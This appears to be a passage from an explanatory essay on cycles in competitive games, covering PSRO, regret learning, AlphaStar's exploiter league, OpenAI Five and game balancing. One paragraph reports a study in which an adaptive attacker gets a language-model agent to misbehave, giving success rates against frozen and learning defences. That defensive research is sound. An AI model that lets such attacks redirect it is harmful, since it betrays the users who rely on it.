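In round 2, the pool holds rock and paper. Its equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the best reply is scissors, and the round 3 pool contains all three signs. If the policies in the pool are instead weighted equally, paper and scissors do equally well in round 3, and the table shows the choice of scissors. The newest policies keep cycling, but the mixture as a whole improves. If we always break ties by switching signs, the pool in round 9 holds four rocks, two papers and three scissors, and the best reply to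 it wins only 1/9 of a point per game, compared with a full point in round 1.

PSRO finishes quickly here because there are only three signs, but it needs all three. Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example of the worst case, in which the method must find every strategy in the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) consider games that divide into layers, where every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. They prove that when each new policy must beat the entire pool before it replaces a member, progress is guaranteed if the pool has at least as many policies as the lowest layer it occupies.

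Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on Colonel Blotto, with 10 coins to divide among three areas. The final policy from self-play did worst, but a pool of every version self-play had produced slightly outperformed PSRO with either equal or equilibrium weights. In a related game, self-play still came last. Much of the benefit in Blotto thus seems to come simply from keeping old policies. The researchers' own variant, which trains each useful policy only against the opponents it already beats or ties with, did best in both games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for better weights.

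Training against a pool of opponents protects a policy only against the kinds of opponent the pool covers. *PoolFlip* (2025) trained a defender with PSRO in a simulated contest for control of a computer resource. The defender did best against new attackers whose timing was a multiple of the timing it had trained on. DeepMind found that even fictitious play was not enough to produce strong StarCraft II agents.

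### What the order looks like when players learn

An opponent has unlimited time to find and exploit a weakness in a frozen policy, but a player who adapts after losing may fix the weakness first. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which studies pricing programs, accordingly defines a strategy as a starting policy plus a rule for updating it. When two of its programs were trained separately and then paired without further updates, they could earn less than they would have at competitive prices.

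Game theory still applies to a player that learns. Over a match of 1,000 games, a starting policy and an update rule together specify how to play the whole match, so they count as one policy in a larger game. The minimax theorem applies to that larger game, and cycles can occur in it too. The order among competitors depends on what they can change and how long they have to change it.

| Competitors | Who loses to nobody | Where cycles remain |
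|---|---|---|
| Frozen policies | Policies with zero exploitability | Among exploitable policies |
| Learners with unlimited games | Learners whose average regret falls to zero | Among learners that others can predict or mislead |
| Learners with few games | Depends on starting policy, learning speed and match length | Possibly among most practical competitors |

Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the games so far and what the player earned. Some learning rules drive average regret to zero against any opponent, and Libratus used a rule of this family to compute its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever signs the opponent has played, at least one sign would have broken even or better if played every time. A player whose average regret goes to zero therefore cannot average a loss in the long run, and two such players tie. Against an opponent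 who plays a fixed mixture of signs, this player eventually wins the mixture's full exploitability.

Learning by itself does not give this protection. If a player always shows the sign that would have done best against the opponent's past signs, an opponent who knows this rule can calculate the next sign and win every game. A player who chose signs at random, without learning, would break even on average.

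In the supplementary information for *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues counted 177 cycles of three programs in a tournament of 19 rock-paper-scissors programs, most of which kept updating as they played. Some tracked how often the opponent played each sign, and others retrained small neural networks after every round. If coin flips had decided every pairing, about 242 of the 969 possible trios would have formed cycles. Adaptation did not produce a total order, though some of the 177 cycles may be noise, since this field too included a player that chose at random.

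In a short match, a player's starting strategy can matter more than its ability to learn. No one can explore 10^161 poker decisions during a match, so a good fixed policy can beat a learner with a weak starting point. Match length can also change which player is more likely to win. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (2026) describes a chess player with two styles, both of which lose on average to an opponent with one fixed style. In the attacking style she wins 45% of games and loses 55%. In the defensive style she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest. In a two-game match she attacks first, then defends if she won and attacks again if she lost. She wins the match 38% of the time (0.45 × 0.85) and loses it 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), even though she scores fewer points per game than her opponent on average. Her advantage depends on the opponent not adjusting to the score.

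### Experiments with fixed and adaptive opponents

A frozen neural network can still react within a match, because its input can include what has happened so far. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not a zero-sum game. The models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people. If the network restarts after a match with no memory of it, however, it is in the same state as before, and an opponent can practise against it again.

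Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) shows how predictable language models can be. He had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one version, the prize for matching on "Top" was eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, the matching player should still choose Top only half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other frequency. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. An opponent who always chose the other side would earn about 1.95 to 2 base prizes a game, compared with 1.5 against an equilibrium player.

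When both options were equally attractive, most of the models chose whichever one the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. The models' choices looked balanced overall only because Foster had varied the order. With access to a random number generator, the models were much better at carrying out a stated mixture, but most remained exploitable. Foster notes that if these habits persist across deployments, experience against one copy of a model could help an opponent against other copies. Even opponents who meet each copy only once could then learn from one another's games.

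Continued updating helped in a security test. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) measured how often an adaptive attacker got a language model agent to misbehave. The attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 13.4% against a defence frozen after its first 100 cases, and 9.4% against one that kept learning. The frozen defence achieved most of the reduction, but continued learning cut the remaining successes by almost a third.

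Lyu and Xu's main result concerns the attacker, who tries a strategy in practice games and has to decide whether to use it once for real, while the opponent watches and repairs its own weaknesses. They prove that no rule for ending practice can be reliable if it depends only on what both sides have seen, because the opponent can work out when practice will end and make the repair just before the real game. The attacker needs randomness that the opponent cannot see, just as a rock-paper-scissors player does.

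Even with private randomness, practice takes much longer against an opponent that might adapt. Let q be the target win rate, Δ the strategy's initial margin above it, and ε the acceptable chance of an error. Lyu and Xu show that the required number of games grows like q(1 − q)/(ε × Δ²), compared with q(1 − q) × log(1/ε)/Δ² against an opponent known never to change. For a target of 60%, a true starting win rate of 70% and a 5% chance of error, the formulas give, ignoring constant factors, about 480 games against an opponent that might adapt and 72 against one known not to. The larger figure applies even if the opponent never changes, because the player cannot know that in advance. The opponent's weakness also has to last throughout this practice, so the player could not reliably exploit an opponent that fixes the weakness within a few dozen games.

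## What did AlphaStar's league of exploiter agents show?

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Both players act in real time and see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes.

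Strategies counter one another because a player doesn't have the resources to build everything and because counters take time to prepare. For example, Hydralisks are strong against flying Mutalisks, but a Zerg player needs two other buildings before producing any Hydralisks, and starting on them after the Mutalisks appear may be too late. DeepMind compares three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, to rock, paper and scissors. Blizzard, the game's publisher, keeps adjusting such match-ups in balance patches.

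### Twelve agents and their saved copies

Neither self-play nor fictitious play produced strong enough agents for StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's solution, a league of 12 agents that kept learning, plus frozen copies of those agents saved along the way. All 12 started from networks trained to imitate people on 971,000 recorded games, and then improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it wins more often.

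| Agents | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Restart from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| 3 main exploiters, one per race | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them if the exploiter is losing heavily | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
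| 6 league exploiters, two per race | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, calculated from the published settings that a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. Restarting helps an exploiter find a new weakness, and its strategy doesn't have to work against anyone else. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone.

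In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised DeepMind, showed the interviewer a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals attributed this habit to reinforcement learning and especially to the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably have slipped through the gap.

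The league also changed how agents choose among saved opponents. Fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time, and it gives little reason to fix a rare weakness. An agent that beats 99 saved players in every game and loses every game to the hundredth still has an average score of 99%. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) picks difficult opponents more often. If x is the agent's win rate against a saved player, the probability of meeting that player is proportional to

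(1 − x)^p,

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x × (1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength, because an agent learns little from losing every game. The next table shows how often an agent would meet four saved players under each rule, with p set to 2 as an example.

| Agent's win rate against the saved player | Fictitious play | PFSP, hardest first | PFSP, similar strength |
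|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 76% | 21% |

Favouring the hardest opponents pushes an agent to improve its worst result instead of its average.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately in smaller experiments. These used one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full training. They rated the main agents against 17 agents that each followed a chosen strategy, such as an early rush, and 40 early players from the full league.

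The AlphaStar team also compared whole leagues. Each league uses the mixture of its own players that is hardest to exploit, and its score is its expected result against the other league. A high score means that a league can exploit others without being very exploitable itself.

| League | Main agent's Elo | League's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
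| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The full league's lead of 284 Elo points is a smaller advantage than the same lead would be in chess. The paper gives two formulas for its rating scale, which convert the lead to an expected score of 67% or 76%, compared with 84% under the chess formula. Part of the last gain may also come from practice against similar opponents, since 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters. The league scores are stronger evidence, because they rose from 6% to 62% and measure what exploiters are supposed to improve.

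Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a league with only main agents. For each method, the researchers recorded the agent's Elo rating and, to measure forgetting, its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | About 70% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
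| PFSP only | 1273 | About 70% |
| Fictitious play only | 1143 | About 70% |

Self-play alone produced nearly the highest rating, but on average the current agent lost more often than not to at least one of its past versions. If each new version beat the one before it, a loss to an older version completes a cycle. The rating barely reflects these losses because it averages over many opponents, and agents trained by self-play improved quickly against most of them. Agents trained by fictitious play could still beat their old opponents but improved slowly. Combining self-play with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) produced a high rating and little forgetting.

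Human data mattered even more than exploiters in these tests. The agent's Elo was 1540 with human data and 149 without it. A successful StarCraft strategy may need thousands of actions in the right order, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. Exploiters that restart from the imitation network therefore draw on strategies people had already discovered.

### Cycles inside the league

Vinyals and colleagues counted the three-player cycles among the saved players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents.

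The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because most groups of three include an exploiter. If the counts cover the whole league, its roughly 900 players form 121 million groups of three. Han and colleagues estimate that each of the three main agents contributed 86 saved players, and those 258 players form 2.8 million groups. Cycles then make up about 2.5% of the groups with an exploiter and 0.007% of the groups without one, so they are still about 350 times as common in groups with an exploiter.

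These results count against putting all the players on a single scale. An exploiter that loses to many other players can still beat a main agent that is much stronger overall. But the main agents could nearly be ranked in a single order, with newer ones consistently beating older ones. The researchers also computed the equilibrium mixture of all the saved players at each stage of training, and recent players made up most of it. One player joined the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents beat it completely. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

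The two findings are consistent if a single scale describes agents that train against everyone but does not describe specialists. But the order among main agents is partly a result of the training method. Each main agent practised against its predecessors, mostly the ones it found hardest to beat, which removes cycles whenever they appear. Independently trained agents of similar strength might form many more cycles. The equilibrium also covers only strategies that some agent in the league had found.

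### AlphaStar against people

In 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system, under anonymous accounts. The agent could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, as people do. Its final version played 30 games with each race and reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three. It was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The network trained only to imitate people was rated above 84%.

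Players on Battle.net did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, so they couldn't practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games therefore do not directly measure how easily people could exploit it under repeated play. They ended their test of a mid-training version early because its account was no longer anonymous.

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind published the results in January 2019. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and could see all visible areas at once without moving a camera. DeepMind drew them from the equilibrium mixture of its league and used none of them twice, so the professionals could not use one game to learn the weaknesses of their next opponent.

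MaNa then won an exhibition game against a single prototype that had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. DeepMind's internal ratings had put its camera agents well above MaNa's level. One game is weak evidence, and the camera and the short training could both have contributed to the loss, but the result shows that ratings from games among agents may not predict results against a person. After the Battle.net test, MaNa said he could still see some of the final system's weaknesses.

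The replays that DeepMind released contain specific examples of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers near the opponent's base early in the game. Han and colleagues describe a game in which AlphaStar ignored a human player's worker hiding on its side of the map, then lost to an early attack with towers and workers. Vinyals and colleagues had tested AlphaStar against 17 strategies, including a cannon rush, but testing against a program's version of a strategy was not enough to prevent losses to people who used it.

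### OpenAI Five's public matches

OpenAI ran the kind of test that AlphaStar did not have, using its program OpenAI Five. The program played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program trained against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, without any exploiters. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

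OpenAI had reason to expect weaknesses. Its earlier one-against-one bot had beaten professionals, but OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes an event where players tried to beat it by any means they could find, over more than 1,000 games. Several tricks worked, including luring the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player as soon as the soldiers appeared.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to see whether they could exploit it. The program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned. Without those games, it won 99.0%. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the program had stopped learning, so every team faced the same policy.

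The 42 losses were spread unevenly among 29 teams, one of which won 10 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams won three in a row, while GamesBeat counts three teams with at least three wins, including the one with 10. GamesBeat's count fits the totals better, because Engadget's would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams.

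The team's 10 wins were probably not luck. The matches were open for 78 hours, enough for about 100 games of 45 minutes, and a team with a 1% chance of winning each game would expect to win only one. The team must have been much better than the average challenger or found a strategy that worked repeatedly. The published totals aren't enough to determine which is true, or how many games the team lost.

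OpenAI Five trained without exploiters and still lost very few games, so exploiters may not be necessary for a program to do well against the public. The comparison with AlphaStar is loose, however, because OpenAI Five's games used a restricted set of heroes, which left fewer strategies to defend against, and most teams had little time to study the program. A group of professionals might also have found weaknesses in a month that did not show up in four days of public play.

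### Later StarCraft leagues

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power, processing training data at about one-fiftieth of the speed. In five days of Zerg against Zerg, all the agents in their league came to rely on the same few units. The exploiters were also too weak, because each had to start again from the imitation network and had too little time to catch up with the main agent, which never restarted.

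TStarBot-X used exploiters that needed less training to become useful. Some started from networks that specialised in a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter, either the most successful one or one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. The new league used a wider range of units. Its main agent won nine of ten games against two players in the Master league, one level below Grandmaster.

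Exploiters can also teach a main agent bad habits. One strong exploiter in the TStarBot-X league walled off its base and then attacked with Mutalisks, which fly. For a time, the main agent built air defences against any opponent who built a wall, even when there was no sign of an air attack. Those defences waste resources against an opponent who is planning a ground attack.

Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues at Tencent saw a similar decline in their own copy of AlphaStar, but suggest that the exploiters had become less able to find weaknesses that still existed.

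They tested this by building better exploiters for their program, ROA-Star. In half of their runs, the exploiters concentrated on strategies the main agent had trouble carrying out, and in 30% they started from a copy of the main agent and refined one of its most successful strategies. The researchers also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded scouting that improved the predictions. After ten days of training, they evaluated the main agents from both leagues against every saved player from both.

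| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The copy of AlphaStar won most of its games but almost always lost to at least one opponent. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation, since the copy's own exploiters had been becoming less effective while serious weaknesses remained. The original AlphaStar may have been much harder to exploit, because the copy had only about 5% as many training steps. In a shorter experiment, the worst-case win rate rose from 6% to 21% with better exploiters alone, to 19% with predicting the opponent's strategy alone, and to 50% with both. An agent that recognises a rush in time can defend against it even if it has never met that particular exploiter.

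After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, in two sessions a week apart. The professionals could watch replays between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of the players were paid more for a win than for a loss. ROA-Star started well against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it and tried new strategies. It finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat it consistently, but 20 games each are too few to tell whether its win rate would have kept falling.

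## Are the cycles built in by game designers?

Game designers write many of StarCraft II's counters into the rules as numbers. The Colossus, a Protoss walking machine, used to deal 10 points of damage, plus 5 against units labelled "Light", such as Zerglings. In July 2026, Blizzard changed these numbers to 12 and 3 (*StarCraft II 5.0.16b Hotfix Patch Notes*). The Colossus still deals 15 points to Light units but now deals 20% more to everything else, so it is less specialised against them.

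*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) uses the term explicit intransitivity for games whose rules fix what beats what, as in rock-paper-scissors. StarCraft II is a milder case because a damage bonus only shifts the odds, and a large enough army can defeat its counter.

Designers also use timing to create counters. In Age of Empires II, a medieval strategy game, the Vikings can gain an early advantage on water, while the Turks get especially powerful gunpowder units late in the game (Horrigan, 2022, *Playing for the Legend in the Age of Empires II Online Community*). Which is stronger depends on how long the game lasts.

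Cycles are useful to designers because if one unit were best against everything, players would build only that unit. *Balancing Intransitive Relationships in MOBA Games Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls balanced cycles critical to strategic depth and to keeping players.

### How designers remove dominant options

When one option wins too often, designers can weaken it or strengthen its rivals. Blizzard weakened a deck called Pure Paladin in Hearthstone, a card game in which players build their decks before they meet. Its *26.4.3 Patch Notes* describe the deck as "a dominant power outlier at all levels of play". Blizzard raised the mana (the resource players use to play cards) needed for the deck's best card from 5 to 6, and also raised the mana needed for two other cards. It expected people to keep using the best card after the change.

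The July 2026 patch for StarCraft II strengthened Protoss and Terran to help them against Zerg. Blizzard cut the price of the Command Center, Terran's main building, from 400 minerals to 300, and raised the price of upgrading one to a Planetary Fortress, an armed version, from 150 to 250. A fortress therefore still costs 550 minerals in total, but a base without that upgrade is cheaper.

An earlier patch changed the economy. Its test-server version cut the number of starting workers from 12 to 8, and Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 PTR Patch Notes* list greater strategic diversity as one of the aims. The released version also replaced the maps, according to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*. Maps affect balance too, since a short route between bases favours early attacks.

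PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026) points out that the cut in workers almost completely reversed a change from 2015. The July patch also lowered the supply cost of the Ghost, a Terran unit, from three to two, after Blizzard had raised and lowered it several times.

Such reversals are easier to understand if small changes can have large effects. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) simulated duels between one character and a fixed opponent, varying the character's attack power and speed. At some settings, a small change in either one moved the win rate abruptly past the acceptable limit. Attack power and speed also interacted, so a designer could not find their limits by adjusting one at a time.

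Researchers have started to automate this work. In *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020), the designer specifies which options should beat which, and an algorithm adjusts the game until matches between programs produce those results. In one demonstration, the algorithm starts from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors and paper draw, and searches for payoffs that complete the cycle.

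### What "balanced" means

StarCraft players usually judge balance by the win rate in each pairing of races. Game Informer's *StarCraft II Factional Win Percentages Converging On 50 Percent* (2011) reports results that a fan collected for top players. Terran won 57% of its games in November 2010. By May 2011, it won 51.8% against Zerg, and the other two pairings were within a point of even. Patches probably contributed, but players also had six months to learn how to beat Terran, and we can't tell from these figures how much each mattered.

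A 51.8% win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 13 Elo points, so even if the three races formed a cycle of that size, it would hardly affect a forecast. Keeping every pairing near 50% prevents both dominance and cycles between races. A looser standard, which only requires each option to win half its games on average, allows cycles of any strength, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Win rates can also hide an imbalance. *A Closer Look at How we Measure Balance*, a post on a StarCraft community site, warns that these statistics assume that differences in skill between players average out. Online matchmaking makes the problem worse. Suppose playing Terran is worth 50 rating points. Terran players then climb until their opponents are 50 points more skilled than they are, and after that they win half their games even though Terran is the strongest race.

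A game full of counters can still have a clear favourite. In Age of Empires IV, spearmen are strong against horsemen, horsemen against archers, and archers against spearmen. Yet in AoE4 World's *Solo Ranked* table of 23 civilisations, the Macedonian Dynasty wins 56.1% of its games and has a losing record against only one rival, the Golden Horde. The Macedonians win 49.0% of those 445 games, which is indistinguishable from an even record.

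In AoE4 World's *Quick Match 1v1* table, a different civilisation, the Sengoku Daimyo, wins 57.6% of its games overall and has a winning record against each of the 21 others. This table has one fewer civilisation than the other table, so the two may cover different versions of the game. The triangle among soldiers need not produce a triangle among civilisations, because most civilisations can train all three types of soldier.

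In other games, more of the counters are between the options that players choose. Lin, Shih and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games*, analysed 1.3 million matches of Age of Empires II and 10.2 million of Hearthstone. They tested how often a model could identify the stronger of two options in matches it had not seen, first with one rating per option and then with a separate prediction for each pairing. They also counted the options whose ratings predicted a score within a few points of even against the top-rated option.

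| | Age of Empires II | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with one rating per option | 64.5% | 81.2% |
| Correct with a prediction per pairing | 75.7% | 95.4% |
| Options within 2 points of even against the top one | 9 of 45 | 1 of 58 |
| Within 4 points | 25 of 45 | 3 of 58 |
| Within 8 points | 44 of 45 | 9 of 58 |

Ratings miss a good deal in both games. In Hearthstone, the top deck, Treant Druid, stood well above the rest. Another deck, Aggro Paladin, was its clear counter, but the ratings imply that Aggro Paladin would score only 44% against it.

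Lin and colleagues also counted the options that no other option outperforms against every opponent. With their most detailed model, all 45 civilisations in Age of Empires II met this criterion, so they conclude that the game has a counter to almost any civilisation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because much of the model's detail was noise. The model matched 98.9% of the results it was trained on, but a model of the same size got only 75.4% right on new matches. Random errors alone would also stop most civilisations from outperforming a similar one against all 45 opponents.

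Lin and colleagues warn that designers who aim only for 50% win rates can make every option nearly identical, leaving the game with neither dominance nor cycles. They recommend counting the distinct counter relationships and increasing their number, so a designer who followed their advice would add cycles on purpose.

### Why this biases the evidence

StarCraft II and Hearthstone are weak evidence that every strategy has a counter, because Blizzard put many of the counters there. When an option had no adequate counter, Blizzard weakened it or strengthened its rivals. In a contest without a designer, one approach might beat all the others and nobody would correct it. The frequency of cycles in a patched game is therefore a poor guide to their frequency elsewhere.

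Games that nobody patches can also be a biased sample, because players abandon games in which one approach always wins. Most adults stop playing noughts and crosses once they learn a simple policy that never loses. Researchers have millions of results only for games that people kept playing. Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned games, so the size of this bias is unknown.

Players also stay with games for reasons other than balance. Horrigan's essay, which Bertrand and colleagues cite for cycles in Age of Empires II, is mainly about such reasons. Horrigan studied the community around T90Official, who broadcasts matches with commentary. Players there admire a "legend", someone who succeeds or entertains with a risky, funny strategy. Some play on maps covered almost entirely in trees, or with modified rules that make units explode when they die, and accept the poor balance because they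 enjoy the novelty.

Horrigan describes the villager rush, an early attack with workers. It rarely overwhelms the opponent, but it can disrupt plans that need more time to develop. The rush may be part of a cycle in which it beats slow plans and loses to sturdier strategies, but Horrigan gives no win rates to establish that such a cycle exists.

His main example is an eight-player match that a technically poor player won by holding a relic until a timer ran out. Players could make and break alliances, which can let a weaker player win without any cycle between strategies. Lin and colleagues' match records are much better evidence of counters in Age of Empires II.

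### Games that nobody patches

Chess and Go provide a test of whether designers build in the cycles, because both sides have the same pieces and no company adjusts the games when a strategy becomes too strong. Go does offset Black's advantage of moving first by giving White extra points called komi, 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. In 2002 the Japanese professional association raised komi from 5.5 to 6.5 because Black was still winning more than half of the games.

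Adjusting komi resembles a patch in that officials change a number to bring a win rate closer to 50%. But komi only compensates White for moving second, and does not make one style of play counter another. A komi that is too low favours Black and one that is too high favours White, though players who swap colours benefit equally.

Despite this, Go has cycles. Two AlphaGo variants and the program Zen formed one, and a later section covers amateur-level tactics that beat superhuman Go programs. So cycles can arise without a designer intending them. The stone-taking game in an earlier section shows how errors alone can produce them.

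| Game | Adjusted for balance? | Hidden or simultaneous choices? | Evidence on cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | No | Strong human players mainly transitive |
| Go | Komi only | No | Results among programs mainly transitive, with at least one cycle |
| StarCraft II | Patches and maps | Yes | Human players mainly transitive, but less so than in chess; many cycles involving exploiters |
| Colonel Blotto, Kuhn poker | No | Yes | Researchers consider both cyclic |

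The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that cycles come mainly from patching. Nobody patches Colonel Blotto or Kuhn poker, yet both are cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues put AlphaStar's results in the mostly transitive group, together with Go, although Blizzard had spent years balancing StarCraft II. In this small set of games, hidden or simultaneous choices predict cycles better than patching does.

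The comparison has a selection problem, because researchers chose Blotto and Kuhn poker partly for their interesting mixed strategies. The player populations also differ from game to game. StarCraft II differs from chess in too many ways for anyone to attribute its extra cycles to patches. A fairer test would compare patched and unpatched versions of one game, using the same players.

The selection effect removes simple games with a known best approach, but the games that remain, such as chess and Go, need not be full of cycles. A game can survive because it has counters or because it is too hard to solve. Chess has a safe strategy, but nobody can compute it, so the game remains interesting without built-in cycles.

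### Which findings survive

The mathematical findings do not depend on how a game came to exist. A single rating cannot represent a cycle, and wherever cycles exist, self-play can keep returning to the same strategies without progress. The theorem covered in the next section, that long cycles exist in almost any sufficiently rich game, also holds regardless of a game's origin. The cycles among Go programs are still evidence that cycles can occur without deliberate balancing.

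Estimates of how common cycles are do not carry over as easily to other games. AlphaStar's league contained about 3 million cycles involving exploiters, but StarCraft II's designers wanted every army to have a counter. The large gains from pairing-specific predictions in Hearthstone and Age of Empires II are also hard to generalize. All these figures describe the versions of the games that researchers happened to sample.

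Evidence of order in patched games seems to hold up better than evidence of cycles, because designers were working against order. If designers build counters into StarCraft II and its human players still fall mostly into one order, unbalanced contests might be expected to be at least as orderly. This inference is weakened, however, because balancing the races removes one reason a less skilled player might beat a more skilled one, namely having the better race in that pairing. Patches may therefore add cycles among strategies while making the ranking of players more consistent.

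Balancing can also hide dominance. The StarCraft II figures for May 2011 show three nearly equal races, but Terran's figure had been 57% six months earlier. Patches also interrupt the search for a best strategy, since players have to start again when the rules change, and an option that would eventually have beaten everything may never do so. If a different option was strongest in each version, records that combine several versions can contain a cycle that no single version had, like the three seasons of a league described earlier. To find out what happens without a designer, researchers would have to analyse each version separately and include the dominant options that later patches removed.

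## Do the cycles shrink as play gets stronger?

In 2020 Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people play are shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, with height standing for strength and width for the number of cycles at that strength. The worst possible policies, at the bottom, lose to almost everyone and so form few cycles. In the middle, many styles of play are about equally good and counter one another. The hypothesis predicts fewer and fewer cycles towards the top, until only perfect play is left.

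If the hypothesis is right, cycles disappear as players improve, and the strongest agents in a game could be ranked even if average ones could not.

Part of the answer follows from definitions. A policy that never loses to another policy can't belong to a cycle, and neither can one that never beats another. If near-perfect play means low exploitability, cycles near perfect play must also be weak. When every policy in a cycle has an exploitability of at most 0.02, none of them can lose to another by more than 0.02 points a game, so the winner scores at most 51%.

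Weak cycles need not be rare, however. In rock-paper-scissors, cycles get weaker as play improves, but no less common. Suppose three players choose at random 90% of the time and play a favourite sign the other 10%, each with a different favourite. Each has an exploitability of 0.1, and they form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.01 points a game (0.1 × 0.1). If they play their favourites half as often, the margin falls to a quarter of that, but the cycle remains.

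### Cycles too long to write down

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that long cycles exist in almost any rich game. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before a win or a loss is out of reach. One bit is a choice between two options. Any such game contains a cycle of at least 2^n policies, and the proof builds one:

1. Number 2^n policies, and write down any table of who should beat whom.
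2. Each policy uses its early moves to signal its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Both policies look up their pairing in the table.
4. Since a win and a loss are both still possible, they play the rest of the game so that the listed result happens.

The table can hold any pattern of results, including a cycle in which policy 1 beats policy 2, policy 2 beats policy 3, and so on until the last policy beats the first. Two bits are enough for a cycle of four policies, and ten bits are enough for a cycle of 1,024.

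For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues put the figure at 1,000 bits or more. If the players leave the centre point of the 19×19 board empty and each fills only its own half of the other 360 points, no stone is ever captured. Each player can then fill its 180 points in any of 180! orders, so the choice of order conveys about 1,094 bits. The policy that is supposed to lose then resigns. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, a number with 302 digits.

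Real players will never meet this cycle, because its members share a code and a table, and the loser cooperates by resigning a game it could have kept playing. The proof relies only on the facts that Go games are long and players can resign, so it doesn't show how often independent players who are all trying to win form a cycle.

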